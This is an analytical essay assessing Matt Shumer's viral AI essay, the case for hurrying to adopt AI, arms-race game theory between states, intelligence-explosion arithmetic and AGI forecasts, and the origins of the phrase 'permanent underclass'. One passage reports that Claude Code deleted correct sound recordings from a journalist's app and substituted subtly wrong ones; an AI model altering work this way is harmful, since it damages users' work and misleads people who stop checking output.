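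Shumer's personal experience is also selective evidence. He describes telling an AI what app he wants, leaving for four hours and returning to a finished product that is "usually perfect". Others noticed a similar jump, including the developer Simon Willison, who wrote in January (Willison, 2026) that the models of November 2025 felt like an "inflection point" for harder programming problems. But Shumer doesn't name an app anyone could inspect. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, by a teacher of business executives who uses Anthropic's Claude Code heavily, reports that the tool made basic mistakes three times in one day.

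Shumer then extends his experience to law, finance, medicine and other fields. "We're not making predictions", he writes, because the change has already happened to programmers. That may be true of programmers, but his claim about lawyers is a forecast, and evidence about programming supports it only weakly. Tests can show whether a program works, but there is no comparable way to test whether a contract serves the client.

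One of his predictions is specific enough to check. He wrote that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it will almost certainly do it "near perfectly" in six months. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, but they still failed at more than half of them.

Shumer's main evidence about jobs is a forecast by Dario Amodei that AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Shumer adds that many people in the industry think this is too conservative, but he doesn't mention that others in business thought it was too drastic. Two weeks earlier, *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn't coming for jobs as fast* (Kahn, 2026) had reported such disagreement from the World Economic Forum's annual meeting.

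Shumer's advice is the best-supported part of his essay. He tells readers to pay $20 a month for a good model, try it on real work for an hour a day, save money and avoid debts that assume a steady income. Most of this is cheap and sensible even if AI progresses slowly. But there is no support for his claim that six months of daily practice will help readers understand what is coming better than 99% of the people around them, and Weeks reports that 14% of workers already use generative AI every day.

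The advice also fits badly with the forecast. The technology writer M.G. Siegler had Claude write a reply to the essay and published it with his own in *Love It If We Made It* (Siegler). Claude wrote that nobody would recommend an hour a day of experimenting to people two weeks away from a pandemic. Shumer writes that AI is improving at whatever a displaced worker might retrain for. If so, learning to use AI may only delay the loss of a job.

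### The response to Shumer

Weeks and several other critics agreed with Shumer that AI was improving quickly and that people who had last tried it in 2023 had an outdated view of it. Dimension AI Technologies' *Something Big Is Happening* also endorsed the urgency, arguing that paid models differed in kind from those of 18 months earlier. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* describes readers as split between the two views in its title.

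In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Gary Marcus called Shumer's essay "weaponized hype" and objected mainly that it ignored reliability. He criticised Shumer for leaving out the limits of METR's chart, and cited another METR study in which programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. That study used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models that impressed Shumer. Marcus also cited the journalist Kelsey Piper, who sometimes found Claude Code perfect but had also seen it delete correct sound recordings from her app and replace them with subtly wrong ones. He conceded that something had changed, and quoted a programmer friend who thought the change made the tools more dangerous, because people stop checking work that usually looks right.

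Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, accept Shumer's claim about capability but object to the fear. Both hold positions at the Abundance Institute, an organisation that promotes new technology. They argue that AI gives ordinary people abilities that only experts used to have, and that frightened voters push legislators to restrict it. They also see a contradiction between Shumer's remark that a few hundred researchers are shaping the future and his claim that anyone can build an app by describing it. The two claims are compatible, because a few laboratories can decide which models exist while millions of people use them.

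Chilson and Frazier support their optimism with success stories, such as a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness. These are the same kind of evidence as Shumer's account of his working day. They also call for measures including a law like Montana's, which limits restrictions on the use of AI, and a tax credit for AI training. In their version of the urgency argument, people risk missing an opportunity instead of losing a job. But the success stories don't show that these laws would help anyone benefit from AI.

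Some critics were careless too. Kumar, in *Something Big Is Being Sold*, accused Shumer of stripping out the uncertainty when he quoted Amodei's remark that AI "may be" one to two years from building its successor. But the extracts of *Something Big Is Happening* that readers reposted include "may be", just outside the quotation marks. Marcus asked why Shumer hadn't got an AI to write the essay. Shumer wrote the first draft himself but spent hours developing the essay with Claude, according to TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026).

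Shumer stood to gain if readers believed him. TBPN Digest lists his investments in a chip company and in several firms that build tools for AI agents, and his essay invites readers to follow him on X for advice on models. He did disclose that he ran an AI start-up and invested in the field. His record may be a better reason for caution. Kumar recounts that in 2024 Shumer claimed top results for a model called Reflection 70B, but independent researchers could not reproduce them.

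Shumer was more moderate once the essay had spread. According to TBPN Digest, he told an interviewer that it would be years before AI argued cases in court, and that law firm partners might thrive while junior lawyers faced disruption. Chilson and Frazier note that he later said he hadn't meant to scare people. The essay itself says licensed professions will take longer to change, but this was easy to miss beneath the headline comparison with Covid.

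### What later events showed

Shumer's reading of the time-horizon trend held up well. If the horizon had doubled every four months from Claude Opus 4.5, it would have reached about 13 hours by May 2026, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that month. Anthropic also estimated a doubling time of about four months. It said models can "reliably complete" these tasks, but its 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 matches METR's horizon for 50% success, so Anthropic, like Shumer, left out the success rate.

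Anthropic's revenue also tripled in one quarter of 2026, according to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. This counts against sceptics who thought few customers would pay, though customers can pay for a tool without laying anyone off.

Marcus's objection about reliability also held up, since horizons at 80% success remained several times shorter and progress on tasks requiring judgment lagged. Nothing comparable to the spring of 2020 happened in the spring of 2026. Some writers were still sceptical about job losses in July, when Higgins (2026) pointed out in *Don't Panic* that the decline of farm work had not caused widespread unemployment. That decline took a century and a half, so it is weak evidence about a change that might take five years. Amodei made his forecast in May 2025, and the period it covers runs until 2030.

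### Do workers keep a head start?

Weeks writes that workers with AI skills earn 23% more, but gives no source. Even if the figure is right, it may overstate what a worker gains by learning AI, because many of the first people to learn it were programmers and others who already earned more.

How long the premium lasts matters as much as its size. Suppose someone who earns $60,000 a year follows Shumer's advice for six months. About 180 hours of practice, valued at $30 an hour, plus the subscription cost roughly $5,500. A 23% premium is worth $13,800 a year. The practice is worth its cost only if it has at least a 40% chance of earning a premium that lasts one year, or an 8% chance of earning one that lasts five.

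Shumer's own account suggests that particular AI skills become outdated quickly. A couple of months before the essay he was still guiding the AI and editing its work, but by February he just described what he wanted. His skill at guiding it had lost much of its value, and a beginner could skip that stage. Models also get overtaken. According to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, that model ranked second of 148 on Epoch's capability index when it came out in November 2025, and later fell to 61st of 240.

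If half of what a worker learns goes out of date each year, only 3% of a one-year head start remains after five years. If a tenth does, 59% remains. Knowing how to check a contract or a set of accounts probably goes out of date at the slower rate, and it helps a worker judge whether an AI's output is correct.

Shumer concedes most of this. He writes that the advantage disappears "once everyone figures it out", that people will have to rebuild their workflows, and that a habit of adapting is the closest thing to a durable advantage. His case for hurrying is stronger if a worker can turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. A junior analyst who wins a promotion by using AI first may keep the better job after colleagues have caught up. That works for only a few people in each firm, because nobody stands out if every analyst follows the advice.

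### Fear of missing out in companies

In a 2025 IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. IBM sells AI services and benefits from this fear, but the admission is unflattering to the executives who made it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that underinvesting in AI was a much greater risk than overinvesting.

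Pichai's reasoning can be sound for a company that would lose its main business if a rival built better AI. If being left out would cost ten times as much as a wasted investment, investing is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing it is above about 9%. But most companies use AI instead of building it, and a firm that waits two years to install an AI assistant can usually still buy one, which will probably be better and cheaper. Investing can also be rational for an executive even if it is a poor use of the shareholders' money, because an executive who wastes money on AI alongside every competitor will probably keep the job, while one who refuses and turns out to be wrong may not.

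Investors follow each other too. Newcomer's *Startups Work to Impress on X as VCs Look for Buzz* describes TypeSafe AI, a company with no revenue whose launch video drew 36 million views in September 2026. Investors then made offers that valued it at $7.5 billion, 40 times its value less than a month before. The founder had worked at OpenAI and Google and already had investors' attention, but the video gave them little evidence of whether the product would sell. In February, the analyst Benedict Evans (2026) described "scare trades", in which investors sold shares in one industry after another for fear that AI would disrupt it next. They also worried that the $650 billion the four largest technology platforms planned to spend would not pay off.

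Advisers repeat the message. In *Something Big Is Happening*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg used Shumer's essay to urge companies to set up rules that would let them adopt AI quickly without legal trouble. Such rules are useful, but law firms also earn money by writing them.

The returns so far don't show that companies benefit from rushing to adopt AI. Weeks cites a 2026 survey of chief executives by the consultancy PwC, in which 56% of companies investing in AI saw no return and only 12% both raised revenue and cut costs. The survey doesn't show whether early adopters do better, because it doesn't compare companies that started at different times. Some of the 56% may also be paying now for gains that come later.

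Older evidence on companies that were first to sell a new kind of product is discouraging. A 1993 study by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis of about 500 brands in 50 product categories found that almost half of the pioneers had failed. The companies that led their markets early in the growth stage had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Earlier studies had found large advantages for pioneers, partly because they surveyed only companies that had survived. The same selection effect could make early use of AI look more successful than it was, since users who wasted their money write fewer case studies.

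A head start lasts longer when it gives a company something that rivals cannot buy, such as data from its own customers, scarce equipment or customers who find it hard to switch. An AI company that signs long contracts for computing power may gain such an advantage, but a shop that subscribes to the same chatbot as its competitors doesn't.

### The race between states

Governments face a version of the same argument, in which the loss is military or economic defeat by a rival. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), an American organisation that studies technology and national security, discussed Shumer's essay as a question of US policy and national competitiveness. *Situational Awareness* (2024) makes a fuller case for racing. Its author, Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a former OpenAI researcher who later started an AI investment fund. He argues that superhuman AI would give whoever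 has it a decisive military advantage, that China could catch up if the United States is careless, and that a comfortable lead would let the leader slow down for safety when necessary.

The historical evidence for a lasting lead is mixed. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and lost its monopoly in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own, built with help from espionage. Software is easier to steal than a bomb factory, although the chips needed to run it on a large scale are not. A lead in advanced AI could still last if four years were enough to disable a rival's weapons or stop the rival from building its own AI.

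Governments can also be wrong about who is behind. In the late 1950s many American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. Some of those who gave the warning believed it, and the arms makers who profited from it were not necessarily lying.

Critics of racing argue that it endangers both sides. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can move faster by neglecting safety. In their model, the danger grows with the number of teams and can also grow when the teams know more about each other's progress.

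Whether racing makes sense depends partly on how large the shared danger is. Suppose two governments each value winning the race at 10, losing it at −10 and a disaster that harms both at −100. If both hold back, or if both race and neither gets ahead, each gets 0, not counting any disaster. The table shows one government's average result, using invented chances of disaster.

| What this government and its rival do | Low danger: 2% if one races, 5% if both do | High danger: 10% if one races, 15% if both do |
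|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 7.8 | −1 |
| It holds back, the rival races | −11.8 | −19 |
| Both race | −5 | −15 |

When the danger is low, each government does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up at −5 instead of 0. When the danger is high, a government should race only if its rival does. An agreement not to race can then hold if each side can check that the other is keeping to it. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how dangerous advanced AI is and how well governments could monitor each other. Evidence that AI is improving fast raises the value of winning and may also raise the danger, so it doesn't settle whether to race.

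Garbage Day's *AI is still boring and also bad and also expensive*, a September 2026 newsletter, ridiculed the industry for urging Americans to embrace its AI before China's is forced on them. American AI companies gain subsidies and lighter rules from this argument, but the rivalry may still be real. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* makes a more useful objection. Amodei warned of enormous dangers within a few years but proposed transparency rules first and binding ones later, which Transformer considers far too slow for the threat he describes. A mismatch like this can mean that the speaker doesn't fully believe the warning, or that the speaker is asking for what Congress might realistically pass.

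### When urgency is rational

Hurrying makes the most sense when delay causes an irreversible loss. Once a company has published a dangerous model, a government cannot recall the copies, so it has to set its rules beforehand. The fear of a permanent underclass rests on the same reasoning, because people who lose their earning power and own nothing might have no later chance to recover.

Irreversibility can also be a reason to wait. A student who leaves university to join an AI start-up for fear of missing the chance may find it hard to return, but could instead stay and learn the tools in the evenings. When waiting is likely to bring better information, a small step that keeps options open is usually better than a drastic one. Building up savings, as Shumer advises, is one such step.

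Long lead times are another good reason to start early, even if the change is years away. If a bank needs two years to introduce an AI system and expects to need it in three, it has one year to decide. A government that wants more power stations or trained inspectors by 2030 has to begin well before then. A worker who can learn a new tool in a weekend has much less reason to hurry.

Acting early is also worthwhile when learning compounds, so that what someone learns this year speeds up what they learn next year. This is a stronger reason to study mathematics early than to memorise the menus of a program that its makers will redesign. In AI development, a lead could compound if each model helps to build the next. Suppose one laboratory is six months behind another and both double their time horizons every four months. The leader's horizon stays 2.8 times as long as the follower's, and the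 follower always reaches the leader's current level six months later. If instead each doubling takes half as long as the last, starting at four months, the leader's horizon is four times as long when the follower begins and about 12 times as long six weeks later. The case for a lasting first-mover advantage among AI laboratories, and among the states that host them, is therefore much stronger if AI progress speeds itself up in this way.

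## Claims that a singularity is near

The idea that AI could speed up its own progress predates today's AI companies. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century.

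Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity" for the idea in a 1993 essay. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula breaks down, for example because a value becomes infinite. Vinge argued that our ways of predicting the future will break down once something more intelligent than people exists, whether it is a computer, a network or a person with an enhanced brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if such an intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

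The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He meant a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and dated the singularity to 2045, and he kept both dates in a 2024 sequel. He reached these dates by extending exponential trends, mainly in computing power. But an exponential curve has no point at which prediction fails, since something that doubles every year is as predictable in its last year as in its first. He chose 2045 because he calculated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote, and a different threshold would have given a different year.

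### Three claims with one name

People who say a singularity is near may mean that AI will soon match people in most intellectual work, that AI is speeding up AI research, or that this speed-up will sustain itself and become an explosion. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. AI could match people and then improve only slowly, and it could help researchers for years without setting off an explosion.

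In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that leading AI developers thought the singularity had arrived, by which they meant that machines had begun to accelerate their own evolution, a claim about faster research. *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, an essay by a newsletter writer, uses "intelligence explosion" to mean AI that surpasses people at intellectual work. In *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, Pethokoukis (2026) defines the singularity as economic growth so rapid that standard economics is no longer a good guide. The economist Noah Smith wrote in his newsletter Noahpinion that we have entered the intelligence explosion and that not much has changed, which could not both be true under Pethokoukis's definition.

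People also use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. The phrase spread on social media after Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Two METR researchers write that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI development, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others for AI that improves itself without people (METR, 2026).

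*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing. It reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, uses the term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. A tenfold acceleration that later levelled off would be an intelligence explosion under the second definition but not the first.

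Chan's paper has 22 authors, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They conclude that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion. Yet in his newsletter Clark wrote about what will happen "as we get deeper into the singularity". These views are consistent if "singularity" means that AI speeds up research, but a reader who has Vinge's definition in mind will take it as a much larger claim.

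### The explosion argument

Good's argument has one step, from a machine that can design machines to an explosion. A fuller version has four premises:

1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. Extra research effort yields enough further progress to make the next improvement come sooner.
3. Shortages of computing power, data or experiments don't hold progress back.
4. Each cycle of improvement takes little time.

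If an AI system finds a method that halves the computation needed to run AI models, its developer can use the same chips to run twice as many AI systems searching for the next method. Recent versions of the argument mostly concern software, because a company can use a better program immediately, whereas better chips take years to manufacture.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large the automated workforce could be. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and AI systems produce about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. The leading companies employ a few thousand. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would need about as much computing power to run as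 today's models.

Even millions of researchers might not cause an explosion, because ideas can get harder to find. Economists use r for the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, where efficiency is how much AI capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

To see why, suppose that AI does all the research, that each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and that twice as many researchers do twice as much work a month. Because ideas get harder to find, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The time it takes therefore changes by this factor:

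time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

| r | Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 4.2 months | 20 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12 months | about 510 years |

When r is 2, the research needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the AI workforce, so each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. When r is 0.5, the research needed quadruples each time the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. There would then be no explosion, even though AI would still be doing all the research.

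### Can AI do AI research?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that it rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which outsiders can't easily check. The index also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. Even if AI did its 26% instantly, that alone would make research at most 1.35 times as fast. But AI also helps people with their part, so the total gain can be larger, and METR's November estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic is compatible with the index.

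OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Ramez Naam calculates, however, that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 15 minutes, so an agent can complete some tasks that take days and still fail at many short ones. A company can use such an agent profitably if people can quickly tell when it has failed, but the agent is far from able to run a laboratory unattended.

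Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Results on open-ended improvement are weaker. METR tested six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. It gave the models budgets of up to $10,000 to improve on a recent record, and they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. METR estimated that human contributors had needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% increase in speed.

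*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low-hanging ones. This suggests how AI could make striking discoveries without causing lasting acceleration. A new model quickly finds the improvements within its reach, and progress then slows until a better model arrives.

In June, Marcus objected in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog* that Anthropic had shown only faster coding under human control, and that AGI would need new ideas. Anthropic's index has since extended the evidence from code to research in general, though people still supervise the work. Marcus's point about new ideas is harder to dismiss, because the best models still lag on research tasks that require judgment.

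### Does extra research pay off enough?

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. On average across the three areas, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation starts from full automation, which has not happened, and assumes that r stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

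The 90% intervals around the three estimates start at 0.73, 0.38 and 1.07, so two of them include values at which progress slows. With r at 0.73 and the rest of the arithmetic unchanged, the same nine doublings would take about 22 years instead of 17 months. The data are also crude. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in an area. The computing power available to researchers was growing rapidly at the time, so some of the gains credited to ideas may have come from bigger computers, which would make r too high. Leaving out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run would make r too low.

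The underlying estimates also imply that doubling research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is odd, since extra researchers tend to duplicate each other's work, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. If doubling effort only doubled the pace and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months, which is not very different, so the result depends mainly on whether r is above 1.

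Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself, before full automation. The efficiency of AI software and the research effort behind it have both roughly tripled each year, so efficiency has doubled about once for each doubling of effort (r is about 1). Each doubling of efficiency has come with a rise of about 4.5 points on Epoch's capability index. For the loop to sustain itself at that rate, those 4.5 points must also double research effort, so each point has to add about 15% to it.

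Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that compounds at about 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high.

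Other plausible inputs can change the answer. One estimate they list is that efficiency grows tenfold a year across all of AI training. If research effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so a gain of 9% a point would be enough. But if the true gain in productivity is twofold, as in METR's November estimate, the gain is only about 4% a point, below both thresholds.

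Averages over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been growing, and they say in METR's note that they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. Todd reached a similar view in May in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, concluding that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much.

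### Do computing power, data and time hold progress back?

Researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A company with a thousand times as many AI researchers and the same chips can't run a thousand times as many experiments.

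The main question is whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. If researchers can extrapolate from small tests, a larger workforce can get much more out of the same chips. Some techniques do help only in large models. One estimate is that efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones.

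Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get round this by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that work. This is much slower in biology, where someone has to run a physical experiment. AI progress might therefore accelerate in tasks that a computer can check while the rest of the economy changes little. For this reason, Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not quickly produce a superintelligence that is good at everything.

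Whether a singularity in the mathematical sense is possible depends mostly on how long each cycle takes. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into twice the time the first one takes. This is how models give infinite capability on a particular date as a result. But Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that capability can become infinite in this way only if the time per cycle rapidly approaches zero.

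The main training run of a leading model can take three months or more. If every generation took three months and successive generations improved efficiency 2-fold, 4-fold, 8-fold and 16-fold, efficiency would rise 1,024-fold in a year. That is faster than exponential growth, but efficiency would still be finite on any date. Developers can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how far that can go. Ord's result is a weak reason for comfort, because a change of this size would overturn forecasts about jobs or security with or without a true singularity.

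These models imply that a steep chart of test scores can't show whether an explosion has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. When it is above 1, self-improvement amplifies itself. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees faster progress. Measuring the gain in research per point of capability, as Cunningham and colleagues tried to do, is more informative. They ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, which would help outsiders repeat the calculation.

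### Undated claims and dated forecasts

The claim that "the singularity is near" has no date, so people can repeat it for decades, as with the promises of deep hype. They can also declare that the singularity has arrived by choosing a definition that present events already satisfy. The developers in the Axios article were right that AI now helps to build AI, but it already did so to a lesser degree when programmers first used chatbots to write short pieces of code.

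Hinton's statements are more careful. He told Fortune (2026) in June that AI would close the gap with Albert Einstein, maybe not in the next few years but within 20. Chan and colleagues, with Hinton among them, give no date for an intelligence explosion and call it uncertain. They do make an urgency claim, that "the window for action may close" once one begins. Because they argue that governments need years to build safeguards, the claim can hold even if the probability of an explosion is modest. Some of the group work for companies that gain when people think AI is powerful, but the group also proposes that governments put auditors inside those companies, which a firm that only wanted publicity would not welcome.

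In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI system powerful enough that it "could autonomously build its own successor". The word "could" makes this forecast hard to score if no company lets a system try. Participants in a 2025 METR pilot study forecast something easier to measure, whether the growth of effective computing power (chips multiplied by the efficiency of software) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on short-term questions) gave it 8%.

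The AI Futures Project publishes the model behind its forecasts and revises it. Its scenario *AI 2027* put the intelligence explosion in 2027, the year its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered most likely. By publication, his median, the year by which he thought the chance reached 50%, had moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The most likely year can come before the median because the remaining probability is spread over many later years.

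In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put fully automated programming three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before full automation. Kokotajlo subtitled the next update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the project called "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

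The project publishes its reasons for these changes, so readers can see which assumption changed, though critics could still call it evasive to move the date later and then earlier again. Forecasters who follow the evidence should sometimes move their dates in each direction, and someone whose date always stays five years away is probably not responding to evidence. The November title also leaves the team little room to reinterpret its forecast later, although it doesn't show how likely the team thinks 2027 is.

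The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, repeatedly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, publishes the median of its users' predictions, which changes as they revise them, and written criteria for resolving each question. Neither relies on a single model of how AI develops, and both give later dates.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
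| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes four tests including an old video game | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, which passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | Median October 2032 |
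| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

### Why the dates differ by decades

Much of the spread in the table's dates comes from the forecasts being about different events. An AI system could automate AI research in 2027 and still be worse than a good therapist or negotiator, so the earliest and latest dates don't contradict each other. The Metaculus questions require a system to pass certain tests, and one system could pass them all while failing at many office jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so one occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay the date.

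The institute's panel gave a median chance of 80% that AGI would arrive before 2100, and its median year of 2050 assumes that it will. Combining the two answers gives a 40% chance by 2050, so the median year without that assumption would be later. Anyone who quotes "experts expect AGI in 2050" omits the assumption and gives an earlier date than the panel's answers support.

Changing only the wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the year was 2116. Wesney (2026), in *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI*, takes such gaps as a sign that most disagreements about AGI are really about definitions, but these two dates should have been about the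 same, because a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The gap shows that many respondents had no settled view, so their medians deserve less weight than the size of the survey suggests.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different assumptions about feedback. Nine doublings of efficiency take 17 months if r is the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, and 22 years if r is at the low end of one interval. People who agree about everything AI can do today can therefore disagree by decades about when it will reach a given level. The AI Futures Project includes feedback from AI research in its model, while a survey respondent who extends past trends may leave it out or consider it unlikely.

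Some of these assumptions will soon be tested. If there is no sharp acceleration by the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project's latest date will have been wrong. If Anthropic or OpenAI hands nearly all its research to AI and progress still doesn't speed up, that will be strong evidence that r is below 1 or that computing power is the limit. An uneventful 2027 would be only weak evidence for forecasts of AGI around 2050, because most people with earlier dates also gave that outcome a substantial chance.

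## The argument for a permanent underclass

The argument for a permanent underclass requires only that machines will one day do most work more cheaply than people, whether that takes three years or eighty, and with or without a singularity. It is mainly about who will own the machines when that happens.

### The word "underclass"

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal brought the word "underclass" into American debate in *Challenge to Affluence* (1963). He argued that new technology was raising the level of education that jobs required, and that people without it were becoming unemployed and then unemployable. His "under-class" was a group that the economy no longer needed, cut off from a nation that kept getting richer.

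By the early 1980s American journalists were using "underclass" for poor people in inner cities, many of them Black, and defined the group more by its behaviour than by its lack of jobs. Charles Murray argued in *Losing Ground* (1984) that welfare payments had made it sensible for poor people not to work or marry. In 1989 the economist Isabel Sawhill listed the hallmarks of the underclass as violent crime, drug abuse, teenage pregnancy, illiteracy and joblessness, according to City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* (2026). She and Erol Ricketts estimated that about 2.5 million Americans, roughly 1% of the population, lived in underclass neighbourhoods in 1980.

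Some sociologists objected to the word "underclass". William Julius Wilson, who had used it himself, traced the problems of inner cities largely to the loss of factory jobs. In 1990 he suggested "ghetto poor" instead. Herbert Gans argued that the term let better-off people dismiss the poor as undeserving. It was also unclear how permanent the condition was. Mary Jo Bane and David Ellwood found in 1986 that most people who became poor escaped within a few years, although most of those who were poor at any one time were in the middle of a long spell.

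The journalist Jasmine Sun wrote in 2026 that the word "underclass" spread in the 1960s as a name for factory workers left behind by automation. City Journal doubted this, but Sun's account is close to what Myrdal meant by the word, while City Journal's reflects its meaning in the 1980s. The fear about AI revives Myrdal's idea and adds the claim that nobody will be able to escape the underclass.

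### From joke to headline

In 2025 "permanent underclass" became a joke on X. *AI's permanent underclass problem* (Precariat Musings, 2026) claims that its author has been warning since about the end of 2024 about Silicon Valley's belief in such a class. The summary of Kyle Chayka's *New Yorker* article on the phrase called it "an online joke" that "reflects a sincere fear". Chayka compared the underclass with the lumpenproletariat, Marx and Engels's name for the outcasts below the working class.

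The joke was then repeated as a forecast. In *AI might be creating a 'permanent underclass'*, the columnist Van Badham wrote that *The New Yorker* had reported that AI "will create" an underclass of everyone who had not joined the AI industry. She credited the prediction to "OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner", but he had left OpenAI before he published *Situational Awareness*.

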